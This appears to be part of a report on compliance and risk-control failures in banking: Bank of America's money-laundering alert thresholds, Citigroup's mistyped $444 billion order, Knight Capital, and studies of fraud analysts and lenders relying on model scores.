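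These amounts depend on an invented hourly cost, and 750 staff would include some supervisors. But no plausible correction would make $1,200 look like a deliberate choice, because the SARs the bank later filed covered about $450,000 each on average. Managers might also want a lower tolerance for missed cases of suspected terrorist financing than of small-scale tax evasion, since the harm differs so much.

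To check whether it was within its tolerance, the bank would use below-threshold testing on, say, 300 random groups with 15 to 19 points. If six led to a SAR, the measured rate would be 2%, and the bank could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4%, which is within its tolerance. If 12 did, the measured rate of 4% would also be within the tolerance, but the true rate could be as high as 6%, so the bank would need a larger sample before claiming to have met its limit.

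A low percentage can still mean many missed reports. If 40,000 groups scored between 15 and 19 points each month, a 5% rate would mean 2,000 missed reports. The bank should therefore limit the number of missed reports as well as the percentage, and decide in advance who must act if either limit is exceeded. Otherwise managers can discuss a bad result without acting on it, as they did at Bank of America.

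The sample also misses customers whose activity raised no alert. Requests from outside the bank give some idea of how many there are. When a subpoena leads the bank to file a SAR, staff can check whether the software had already opened a case on that customer. If it had for only 30 of 100 such customers, the detection rate for that kind of crime is probably nearer 30% than 80%. The estimate is rough, because the police investigate some crimes much more than others. For several years, law enforcement inquiries, subpoenas and other external events prompted more than a third of Bank of America's investigations, a sign that the monitoring missed a lot.

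### When the threshold came down

The bank lowered the threshold at the end of 2023 and expected investigations to double. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) puts the projected increase at about 16,000 a month. The bank had therefore been investigating roughly 16,000 cases a month, and the old threshold had kept about as many again from being investigated.

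A one-time review of past activity then found nearly 8,900 SARs that the bank should have filed, covering almost $4 billion. This is more than four times the number of late reports in the U.S. Bank case. That count doesn't measure the lower threshold's precision, which also depends on how many cases investigators opened to find the 8,900.

FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. This is plausible, since employing the 750 additional people from 2018 to 2023 would have cost $450 million if each cost $100,000 a year. The penalty is larger, but it also covers other failures, and a bank that expected only a moderate chance of being caught might still have found the savings attractive.

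The lower threshold gave investigators more cases than they could handle. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026), which draws on the OCC's order, reports that some 200,000 alerts from the system had no investigator assigned in 2024. At 16,000 a month, that is about a year's worth of the additional cases, although some of the alerts may have needed much less work than a full investigation. Some of the activity that had previously fallen below the threshold was therefore still unread, now in a queue. Managers could at least count the queued alerts, but that did little for law enforcement in the meantime.

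The OCC (2024) had issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank that December, finding that it had failed to set appropriate thresholds for opening cases and to provide enough resources to investigate them. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) reports that more than a year later the bank was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to its investigators. Hiring more investigators without lowering the threshold would have left them with too few of the right cases, and lowering the threshold without hiring produced the backlog.

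### What was 18 to 44% a share of?

The most widely repeated statistic from the OCC's 2026 order is a range of 18% to 44% for the years 2019 to 2023, but published accounts disagree about what it measures. Crowley and Priamursky, who cite the page of the order, write that it is the share of suspicious activity captured by the system that never went on to an investigation. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, in *Kara para aklamaya göz yumdular*, describes it as a share of the activity that the bank had not sent for investigation, and says the figure concerns missing reports. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes it as the share of all potentially suspicious activity that the bank did not report in a SAR. Crowley and Priamursky's article comes from the same law firm and appeared on the same day.

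The readings imply very different things. Suppose the software captured 100,000 groups of alerts in a year and investigators saw 60,000 of them. On the first reading, the statistic is the share that investigators didn't see, 40%, and nobody knows how many of those 40,000 groups deserved a report. On the second, the statistic describes those 40,000 groups, and between 7,200 and 17,600 of them deserved a report that the bank never filed. On the third, investigators would have had to file reports on more than half of everything potentially suspicious, which seems far too high a rate for a bank's monitoring system.

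The second reading is probably the closest. It fits the bank's own tests just below the threshold, since a wider sample would likely give a lower rate in some years. Ekonomist also reports that senior managers, including the officer responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, received reports containing these figures, and test results are the kind of figure such reports would contain. On any of the three readings, managers knew for years that much suspicious activity was going unexamined.

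### Activity that scored little or nothing

Lowering the threshold could not flag activity that the software gave no points. Event Processor had limited coverage of deposits of negotiable instruments, such as checks and money orders, and did not distinguish money orders from other instruments. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in these instruments, effectively without monitoring.

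For example, the software missed suspicious money orders sent to two online car auction businesses. Between October 2020 and May 2025, the businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, which FinCEN sorted into roughly 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The money orders in a group were often for round sums, with consecutive serial numbers, and added up to just under $3,000, the amount at which identification rules apply. The pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals use their proceeds to buy cars and export them.

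Better monitoring would not have been enough in this case, because the investigators who saw the alerts lacked the authority to act on them. By 2022 the bank had opened more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases on one of the two businesses, and compliance staff recommended closing its accounts. The employees who managed the relationship objected, calling the business "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead.

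For certain exempt customers, the bank even set the points for structuring and for some cash machine risks to zero. Crowley and Priamursky don't explain the exemption, but it was probably from the reports that US banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000, from which they can exempt some established businesses. The bank may have reasoned that a customer whose large deposits need no report has no motive for splitting them up. But it is stranger for an exempt business to start making many small deposits than for an ordinary customer to do so, and the cash might belong to someone else who is using the account.

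Alerts worth zero points also never open a case, however many accumulate, whereas twenty one-point alerts in 13 months do. A safer design would keep the exemption in the software that files cash reports and leave the monitoring weights unchanged, which is roughly what Crowley and Priamursky recommend.

OCC examiners also found gaps by sampling a small part of the bank's $102 billion credit card portfolio. They identified ten accounts with signs of trade-based money laundering, in which criminals disguise their money as payment for goods. When the OCC asked the bank to review the accounts, the bank reported hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions on five of them. The OCC saw no indication that the bank would have reported these transactions without that request.

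### One clearance, reused

In the other suppression fault, when an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the bank's software stored the criteria that had produced it and automatically released later payments whose alerts met the same criteria. Because the software was holding payments, this fault probably arose in screening against sanctions lists, which happens before a payment leaves the bank, and not in Event Processor.

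Suppose a customer pays a supplier whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. An analyst checks the first payment, decides that the supplier is a different company, and clears it. The software then lets later payments to that supplier through without review. This saves her colleagues from checking a harmless name every week, but if she was wrong, nobody will get another chance to notice, and the payments will look like a long record of clean business to anyone checking the account.

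Reusing an analyst's first decision can greatly increase the number of errors. Suppose an analyst recognizes a sanctioned supplier 90% of the time, the bank blocks the supplier once someone does, and each supplier is due 50 payments a year. If an analyst reviews every payment afresh, an average of about one payment gets through for every nine sanctioned suppliers. If the software reuses the first decision, one supplier in ten gets all 50 payments, an average of 45 payments for every nine suppliers. The real difference would be smaller, because an analyst who can see that a colleague cleared the last payment may copy the decision. A careful analyst can avoid doing so, but the bank had built the copying into its software.

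Even a correct clearance can go out of date. An analyst might clear the supplier in March, only for it to be added to a sanctions list or change owners in June. Delayed updates to Bank of America's lists were among the causes of the apparent violations OFAC found there. The criteria for a clearance can also be too broad. If a clearance applies to every payee with a similar name, it covers companies that no analyst has reviewed.

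A bank can still have good reason to reuse a clearance, since repeated alerts about the same harmless supplier waste time. A clearance could apply only to the same payer, payee and account, expire after a few months, and lapse whenever the bank's sanctions list or the payee's details change. The first analyst would write down her reasons, and a second person would approve any clearance before it became a rule. Analysts would then review a random sample of the payments the rule released.

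### The bank's response

In a statement published in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), Bank of America said that "we are responsible for getting it right" and that it had worked with regulators to resolve violations arising from the OCC's 2024 order and FinCEN's investigation. The bank also said that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to financial crime, and that it was far along with the corrections.

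Regulators found that the bank had configured its software badly, knew this from its own tests, and had too few investigators for the cases that better settings would produce. They did not claim that it lacked software or staff in general, so the spending, which may well be real, does not address their criticism. The OCC also found that compliance staff lacked expertise and training. FinCEN complained of unreasonable delays in producing documents, and OFAC gave the bank no credit for cooperation or for its corrections. FinCEN's order requires the bank to review past transactions with a third party and to hire a consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology works.

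### Fixed rules and machine learning

The published accounts do not establish that the bank used machine learning. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether it did, and describe automated systems that followed fixed rules programmed by the bank's investigators. They argue that if a system with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check are even riskier.

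That argument is only partly convincing, because this failure had little to do with how hard the rules were to read. Bank of America's tests revealed the low weights and the missed SARs, and the same sampling would work on a machine-learning score that nobody could explain. Managers who ignored the results for a simple system would probably have ignored them for a complicated one. Readable rules did help in one respect, because an examiner can see that a weight is zero, whereas a model that has learned to disregard a risk factor has no single setting that shows it.

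Machine learning might have produced better weights by estimating from past cases how strongly each kind of alert predicts a SAR. But the bank had investigated few groups that scored below 20 points, apart from its test samples and the customers outsiders had asked about, so its developers would have faced the problem of selective labels.

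## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: a trader clicks past 711 warnings

A trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered $444 billion. At U.S. Bank and Bank of America, software settings had kept many alerts from reaching investigators, but here 711 warnings about the basket of orders appeared on the trader's screen. The trader overrode every warning that the software allowed them to override, and Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time they cancelled the orders.

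Two UK regulators investigated and fined the firm. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the morning itself. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms, fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier incidents and warnings. The German regulator BaFin fined Citigroup's German unit a further €13 million for lacking effective trading limits, a penalty that Banking Dive links to the same incident. The limits in this case were fixed numbers, and nothing in the UK notices suggests that machine learning played a part.

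### How $58 million became $444 billion

May 2 was a bank holiday in the UK, but exchanges in much of Europe were open. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, a trade that would leave Citigroup exposed if share prices fell. A trader on the Delta 1 desk, which handles products that track share prices closely, began selling some of the underlying European shares as a hedge.

The spreadsheet tool that could have built the list of shares was not working. At 08:54 the trader entered the hedge in the desk's order system, PTE, using a ready-made index of European shares. PTE accepts a basket's size in either dollars or index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,684 per unit, the basket came to roughly $444 billion across 349 stocks.

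The trader then checked the size in a field that was wrong that day. The field normally multiplies the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. On a sell order, the minus sign may not have looked strange. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. The units box could also have revealed the error, because it showed 58 million and a $58 million basket would have contained about 7,500 units.

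At 08:56 a box headed "Trade Limit Warning" appeared, with two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first, then clicked "OK" in a second box to give final confirmation of 291 orders worth about $196 billion. Orders began to reach CitiSmart, Citigroup's automated trading system, at 08:56:40. If these times are exact, the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two boxes, while reading the 711 messages at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

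The trader had set CitiSmart to spread the sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes. This greatly limited the damage, because the software sold only a small part of each order at first. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected it to show a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead, it showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

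| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected some because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began to trade some, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could go on trading until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

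### One list for two kinds of warning

PTE listed hard blocks together with soft blocks, which a trader can override. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages among the 711, while the FCA counts 58 orders that the hard blocks stopped. Both figures can be right, because PTE had separate hard limits on an order's value and its number of shares, and an order that broke both would have produced two messages.

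PTE was going to cancel the hard-blocked orders anyway, so only the other 646 warnings needed a decision from the trader. Showing both kinds in one list made it longer and may also have falsely reassured the trader, since someone who sees the software cancelling some orders can easily assume it has dealt with the worst of them.

The trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling. According to the PRA, the most important warning, on the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. PTE raised it for any basket above $100 million, but a trader who scrolled to it would have read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the total value of a basket.) Missing market data had disabled both the trader's usual check and the warning that should have caught a mistake in that check. PTE could evidently calculate a total another way, because the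 final confirmation showed one.

Both regulators criticized Citigroup for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. But compulsory scrolling would have been a weak remedy, because the list filled 40 screens of 18 lines each, and a trader in a hurry would probably have scrolled to the end without reading.

### Hard limits in the wrong place

PTE applied its hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares to each order separately. The typing mistake made every order about 7,650 times too large, so the $2 billion limit could stop only orders that should have been worth more than about $260,000. Orders for smaller holdings in the index went through. Three days later Citigroup cut this limit to $250 million. The new limit would have caught any order that should have been worth more than about $33,000, but smaller orders could still have gone through.

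The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the whole basket, like the one on Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York, would have cancelled all 349 orders. New York had had its limit since May 2013, and in 2022 it stood at $4 billion. London had only the soft warning. For other trades, London already used a hard limit that stopped any order larger than 95% of the number of shares usually traded in a day. That limit would also have cancelled all 349 orders, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

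Citigroup added both limits for the London desk on May 13, 11 days after the incident, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain why the desk had gone nine years without a basket limit. The PRA had already written to the firms it regulates in August 2020 about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the 11 issues in that letter, found weaknesses in all of them and drew up a list of 59 actions.

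Citigroup's staff tested each system separately, so their tests could not easily have exposed the gap. Nobody entered a mistaken order in a test version of PTE, overrode the soft warnings as a careless trader might, and followed the order through CitiSmart to see what would stop it.

### A temporary limit that lasted two years

CitiSmart had its own safeguard, which suspended an order if the share price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. From January 2015 the limit was 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing sharply, staff raised it to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, since a 5% limit would have interrupted many genuine orders. But nobody reviewed the new limit until after the incident, more than two years later.

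On May 2 the 15% limit suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA finds that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. The PRA calls the likely reduction significant, but neither regulator estimates its size. With the index down about 4%, many shares had probably fallen by more than 5% and many others by less, so the old 5% limit would have reduced the damage without preventing it. Citigroup restored the 5% limit on May 5 according to the PRA, or May 6 according to the FCA.

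Traders at Citigroup also changed a size limit in CitiQuote, which produces price quotes for clients, about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. They didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, so most may have been harmless, but nobody independent had checked them. Citigroup reviewed its mandatory trading limits every year, but outside reviewers later found that the 2021 review had overlooked a wrongly recorded limit. They also found that the inventory of limits left out two of PTE's controls, so the review couldn't have caught outdated limits in either.

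### The people who were supposed to notice

Within six seconds of the first orders arriving, CitiSmart raised 284 information alerts, one for each order worth more than $25 million. The alerts did not stop any orders; they only appeared on a monitoring screen for the Algorithmic Service Desk, which watches the trades of Citigroup's own desks. Its staff were on planned leave and had handed the work to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the trader's pop-up.

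That desk normally looked after outside clients' orders and did not usually monitor suspensions of the firm's own orders. Both regulators describe the arrangement for covering absences as a "general understanding". The FCA adds that the absent team was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it.

The covering desk did not escalate the 284 alerts or the suspensions that followed. Its staff were answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out. The PRA points out that the alerts on the staff's own screen were visibly linked to a single desk and trader. The staff learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

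The same monitoring tool had contributed to a loss in May 2018. It listed alerts without ranking them, and the Electronic Execution desk worked through them one after another. An exchange rejected both halves of a client's trade, a large purchase and a matching sale, because they exceeded its size limit. The desk saw the rejected purchase in time to resend part of it, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase cost Citigroup $2.7 million. The firm then said it needed to rank alerts by value. It is unclear from the notices whether the tool did so by 2022.

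A second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for disorderly markets through a system that filtered the alerts from CitiSmart. Both regulators report that only eight alerts got through, but they are inconsistent about which kind. In some passages they say the system removed all but eight of the information alerts (276 of 284), and in others that it removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The second version is more likely, because both regulators also say that the team missed 226 suspensions, but in either case the filter hid most of the value at stake.

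The eight remaining alerts led the team to email the desk that was covering for the absent staff, but not until 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

Citigroup told Banking Dive that the incident arose from "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but the trader found the error while checking a junior colleague's booking. Without that check, the sales could have gone on for much longer.

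Monitoring teams can also miss a problem because no alert appears. In January 2021 a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the firm sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because the disabled check raised no alerts.

### Was it alert fatigue?

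Alert fatigue would be a plausible explanation if the trader had seen many such pop-ups that turned out not to matter. The notices contain one piece of evidence on this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk was hedging a $12.5 million basket when the pop-up warned that some orders carried a price limit. The trader closed the pop-up and sent the orders, and later indicated that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The warning was correct on that occasion, because a software update had wrongly attached price limits to Citigroup's own orders. The orders then traded too slowly, and the firm made a small loss.

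So the desk had already seen a trader dismiss a true warning in the same pop-up box 18 months before the $444 billion basket. Neither regulator says how many pop-ups appeared or what share traders overrode, so "frequently" could mean once a week or 50 times a day. Citigroup may not have known the figures either. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that managers of other share-trading desks in the region did not monitor overrides of soft limits in PTE.

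The other explanation is misplaced confidence in a display. The trader had checked the size of the basket moments before and seen the expected number. Someone sure of the size has a reason to dismiss the pop-up as one more data problem. This fits the definition of over-reliance, since the display was wrong and the correct total was on the same screen. It is less clear why the trader then accepted a confirmation that showed $196 billion. Either confidence in the earlier check or a habit of clicking "OK" could explain it.

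Misplaced confidence seems more likely than habit to be the main cause. The trader checked the size and reacted at once at 09:07 when a number on the risk screen looked wrong, which suggests they had not stopped paying attention to screens in general. Habit probably helps explain why the trader dealt with two boxes in 40 seconds or less. A firm that recorded its overrides could test this. If traders spend as little time on a box with 700 messages as on one with three, they are probably clicking from habit. If they slow down for long lists except when a check field has just reassured them, the display is more to blame.

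### Knight Capital's unread emails

Ten years earlier, staff at the US broker Knight Capital received warnings before the market opened, but hardly anyone read them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers days before August 1, 2012, but missed the eighth, which still held a disused program called Power Peg. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

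Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally review such messages, and there is no sign that anyone was assigned to do so, so "alert fatigue" describes this failure poorly. The SEC finds that a procedure for including these emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That depends on whether a reader would have understood a cryptic message about an old program in time, but staff had almost 90 minutes to ask what it meant.

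When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display limits, so viewers had to know them. The screen also did not raise automatic alerts or stop new orders when an account went over its limit. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too and made the problem worse. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

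### Better warnings and firmer limits

Both cases suggest changes to how firms present alerts and who receives them, but the evidence for those changes varies. Ranking alerts by size is an obvious improvement on a list that puts the most important line last, but the attention experiments described earlier did not test it. The closest support is Ancker's observational study of repeated reminders to clinicians, which gives a reason to merge hundreds of near-identical lines into one. A ranking also needs a rule for missing values. If the software can't calculate the value of a basket, it should put that warning at the top and hold the order until someone supplies the figure.

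A single summary figure would have made the mistake easier to see, but it might not have stopped the trader, who clicked past one in the final confirmation. A comparison might have worked better, such as a line showing that the basket was nearly 2,000 times the desk's $100 million warning level. A firm could easily test this by giving traders simulated orders, some with mistyped sizes, and varying what the confirmation box shows.

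Hard limits have the clearest justification because they don't depend on the trader's attention. A $4 billion limit would stop a $444 billion basket, but it would let through a $58 million order mistyped as $580 million, so the firm still needs soft warnings for ordinary mistakes. A hard limit low enough to catch those would also block genuine large orders, and traders would press for exceptions or split their orders to avoid it. A firm could set the hard limit above any order the desk has a real reason to send, and let only someone outside the desk lift it.

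A temporary limit should have an end date. If Citigroup's staff had raised the price limit for three months at a time, it would have returned to 5% unless someone had renewed the increase and given a reason. The increase could expire during another volatile week, and genuine orders could then be suspended, so whoever owns the limit needs a reminder beforehand.

Some experimental evidence supports naming a person to cover for absent monitors. In the chemical-plant experiments, students with an extra task ignored more alarms, and Citigroup's covering desk had clients to answer. Naming someone would not have given them more time, so the firm would also have had to relieve them of other work while they covered. It could have sent the alerts to the trader as well as the monitors. One message at 08:57 that the trader had just sent 284 orders worth $189 billion would have reached the person best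 able to recognize the mistake and cancel the orders.

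## Fraud analysts and loan officers given a model's score: the experiments

The Citigroup trader's mistake is a single case, so it can't show how often people trust a wrong figure or whether a different display would have helped. Several research teams have given fraud analysts and lenders real or realistic cases, with and without a model's output, and compared the decisions. Most of the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, unlike the students in the experiments on automation bias. But the fraud experiments are very small, and the lending studies mostly measure profits or late payments, so it's hard to tell from them when someone accepted wrong advice.

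### Three analysts and an online retailer's payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on past payments to an online retailer. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, had scored each payment. The researchers used only payments with middling scores, which the retailer sends to a person because the score doesn't clearly indicate whether the payment is fraudulent.

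The analysts accepted or declined 200 payments using the transaction details alone, then 200 with the score added, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Each kind used a different method to calculate those effects (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

With the score, the analysts took about 45 seconds per payment instead of 60, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. When an explanation was added, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but none of these results differed significantly from the score alone. The evidence that the score reduced accuracy was also weak, with a p-value of 0.08. This means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large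 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and most researchers require 5% or less.

### The same analysts, tested again

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the same retailer and payments the analysts had not seen, and reached a different conclusion about both the score and the explanations. The earlier results might have led a manager to hide the score, or at least to show an explanation with it.

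They made four main changes. They set the share of fraud at 15%, the real rate among payments sent for review, instead of 50%. They let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work. They increased the sample to 500 payments for each condition. They also added two sets of fake explanations, one listing random features and the other features that could not matter, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

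They also measured the cost of mistakes in dollars. They assumed that missing a $100 fraud costs the retailer $300, counting fees and the further fraud it attracts, while declining an honest $100 payment costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. The last column of the table gives the revenue lost to mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

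| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
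| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | | | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

This time the score raised the analysts' accuracy significantly, from 77% to 82%. It hardly changed the revenue lost, because they caught about as much fraud as before. The improvement came from declining fewer legitimate payments, and those mistakes cost less than missed fraud. None of the explanations improved on the score alone, and the real ones did no better than the fake ones.

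Accuracy and lost revenue can rank results differently. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who accepted every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. But she would lose about 13% of the possible revenue if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size, a larger loss than any in the table. Analysts given LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, though neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

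### Which change reversed the result?

The different share of fraud explains only part of the contrast. If the analysts had made mistakes at their 2021 rates on a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time without the score and 72% with it. The 2022 figures were 77% and 82%. Restoring the real mix therefore accounts almost exactly for the accuracy without the score, but accuracy with the score was ten percentage points higher than the change in mix would explain.

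The analysts must have used the score differently, or the 2021 result was partly bad luck in a sample of 200. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix may have harmed performance, since analysts used to little fraud will accept too many payments when half are fraudulent. The option to escalate probably helped too, because the study counted every escalated payment as correctly decided. The researchers changed all of this at once, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

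Both teams also showed the conditions in the same order, with the plain details first, the score second and the explanations last. The later displays could therefore look better because the analysts had practised, or worse because they had grown bored. Only three analysts were available for this work, too few for the researchers to vary the order between them.

Speed is the clearest benefit of the score, but most of the time saved came from analysts escalating fewer payments. The average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51. Those averages include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, and the share of payments escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. That drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, so the analysts themselves worked only about six seconds faster per decision.

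Fewer escalations are a good thing only if the analysts were right to feel surer. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score and 12% without it, but they caught no more fraud with it. With LIME they said they were sure of 36%, but they caught a smaller share of the fraud. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance, but it is at least a warning sign when an explanation makes analysts more confident without making them better at catching fraud.

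### Measuring over-reliance

Neither team reported how often the analysts accepted a wrong score. This would have been hard to measure, because a middling score doesn't clearly recommend anything. When a model does make a recommendation, many firms track how often staff agree with it, but frequent agreement could reflect either good judgment or over-reliance.

In an invented example, a model advises analysts on 100 payments and is right on 80 of them. The bank tries two displays, one with a small number in the corner of the screen and one with a bold red or green label.

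| | Small number | Bold label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice the analysts followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice the analysts followed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 80% |

With the bold label, agreement with the model rises by 14 points and accuracy falls by six. A manager who tracked only agreement would choose that label and might report, correctly, that staff had come to trust the model. But staff are then right no more often than the model alone, so the bank is paying for reviews that do not improve accuracy.

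A good display leads staff to follow a high share of the correct advice and a low share of the wrong advice, so these are the two rows that matter. Rejecting correct advice, often called under-reliance, may cost the bank more or less than accepting wrong advice, so the bank should count the two errors separately.

Even the second row overstates the model's harm, since some cases would have fooled the analysts anyway. To measure the effect, the bank needs other analysts to judge the same 20 cases without advice. If they get four wrong, the bold label caused about 12 mistakes, and the other four came from hard cases. Skitka and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the flight simulator.

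### Lenders who could adjust the model

In lending, unlike card fraud, the person reviewing a score may know something about the borrower that no database contains. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the value of that knowledge with 428 lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a credit information service whose neural network estimated whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

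On November 30, 2018, the service gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. An email told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, but many needed a manager's approval. The experiment therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, rather than people with a machine.

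The lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. Over the next three months, their customers' payment behavior and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. The improvement in credit risk was concentrated among private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. Costello and colleagues infer that a model can now gather much of what a lender used to learn from personal contact.

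Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but gained more sales. Not all of these decisions were harmful overrides, because the model predicted late payment, and a supplier may accept some late payment in return for a large order. Sutherland (2021), commenting on the published version in *Technology is changing lending*, also describes both larger falls in late payment and bigger orders.

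The results may not carry over to a bank, because a supplier talks to its customers every month about what they are buying and profits from the goods as well as the credit. Three months is also too short to show how a loan of several years would turn out.

### When overrides lose money

Officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses made much larger changes to a model's advice. The model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each applicant's loan and on what terms. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned.

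The officers' changes improved profit on 52% of the loans but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the bad changes lost more than the good ones gained. A lender that only counted successful overrides would wrongly conclude that its officers were slightly better than the model.

The model had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. The company employed the officers partly to make such approvals, so the figure doesn't necessarily show extreme distrust of the model. From 2021 to mid-2023 the model had decided alone. A legal cap on interest rates then prevented the company from charging risky borrowers more, and the model refused too many applicants. The company brought people back to find the ones worth accepting.

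The officers did better when their notes recorded information that is hard to put in a database, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might be trying to meet a weekly target. Their changes were also less profitable when the industry was unfamiliar or the borrower had other loans. They did worse at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, perhaps because they were tired, but this effect was one of the smallest.

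In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated the officers. After that, their use of informal information added more value, and most signs of self-interest did less harm. Complexity and busy hours did more harm than before, perhaps because the officers were now trying to weigh more things at once. Changing what people are accountable for seems to have helped, as it did in the student experiments, but it didn't give the officers more time.

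This study was not an experiment, so harder cases may explain some of the differences. It also includes only approved loans (the "selective labels" problem), so it can't show whether the officers' refusals saved money.

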